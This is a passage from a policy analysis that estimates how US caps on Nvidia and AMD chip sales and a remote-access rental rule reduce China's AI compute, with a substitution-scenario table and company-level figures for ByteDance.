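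For the country as a whole, substitution is harder. A company that loses H200s may outbid a rival for Ascends, but Huawei's output doesn't rise, so only extra rentals, smuggling and Chinese production add to the country's supply. The table therefore allows for less replacement. It uses two figures for what China could have obtained without the cap if Beijing had allowed the purchases. The higher figure is the 2.3 million chips requested for use in China. The lower is 1.25 million, roughly what Nvidia had in stock or made in early 2026 plus AMD's licensed 300,000. The cap is the 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May.

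| Case | Share replaced | Net loss from 2.3 million | Net loss from 1.25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule, low substitution | 15% | 1.21 million | 315,000 |
| Before the rule, middle | 40% | 850,000 | 220,000 |
| Before the rule, high | 70% | 430,000 | 110,000 |
| After the rule, low substitution | 5% | 1.35 million | 350,000 |
| After the rule, middle | 15% | 1.21 million | 315,000 |
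| After the rule, high | 30% | 990,000 | 260,000 |

With 2.3 million chips, the middle case before the rule implies that extra renting and smuggling replaced about 570,000 H100e. This was probably feasible, since six months of Nvidia sales tied to Chinese users in third countries would supply more than that, based on The Information's figure. The high case after the rule implies replacing 430,000 H100e, which seems close to the limit of what is possible. Without much renting, it would require nearly doubling the smuggling that Epoch AI estimates for 2025 while enforcement is getting stricter.

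All these losses depend on Beijing letting the chips in. As long as its import permits stay far below the American limits, those limits don't reduce the compute that Chinese developers can buy.

How much a sale adds to China's compute depends on how many other chips it displaces. If all 880,000 licensed chips had arrived and displaced nothing, China would have gained 880,000 H100e. The gain would have been about 750,000 H100e if they had displaced 15% of that amount, and about 530,000 if they had displaced 40%. The 40% case is extreme, because Huawei would have lost sales equal to almost its entire output of the 950PR. These figures also assume that buyers would have kept renting and smuggling as before. If having H200s at home had led them to rent less abroad, the net gain would have been smaller, by the same share of the chips that they would have replaced under a cap.

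The remote-access rule also acts as a cap, and it applies to rented compute, which Beijing never restricted. King's lower estimate and ChinaTalk's estimate put rented capacity at 0.67 million to one million H100e. If Chinese companies keep or replace 40% of one million through licences, exempt recommender systems, small rentals and data centres in the United States, the rule removes 600,000 H100e. It removes 800,000 if they keep or replace 20%, and 400,000 if they keep or replace 60%. The reduction need not be immediate, because existing contracts have until February 2027. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

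The rule may remove still more of what Chinese companies had planned to rent. According to The Vanguard USA, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. At the price per H100e that Epoch AI used for the Supermicro servers, that would buy 2.5 to 3.5 million H100e, more than all the chips in China at the end of 2025. The forecast is about twice the annual rate implied by The Information's figure, so it presumably assumes fast growth. Colette Kress replied that other customers are waiting for the same chips and that Nvidia's total revenue won't suffer. If so, the rule would shift computing power to other customers without reducing the world's total.

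Nvidia's halt has removed most of the remaining effect of the purchase caps. ByteDance received about 10,000 H200s in August and still has licences for 75,000 AMD chips, so it could now obtain at most about 85,000 chips in total. A pooled cap of 75,000 would withhold 10,000 of those. At the middle rate of substitution after the rule, ByteDance would be 7,500 chips short, provided that Beijing admitted the AMD chips.
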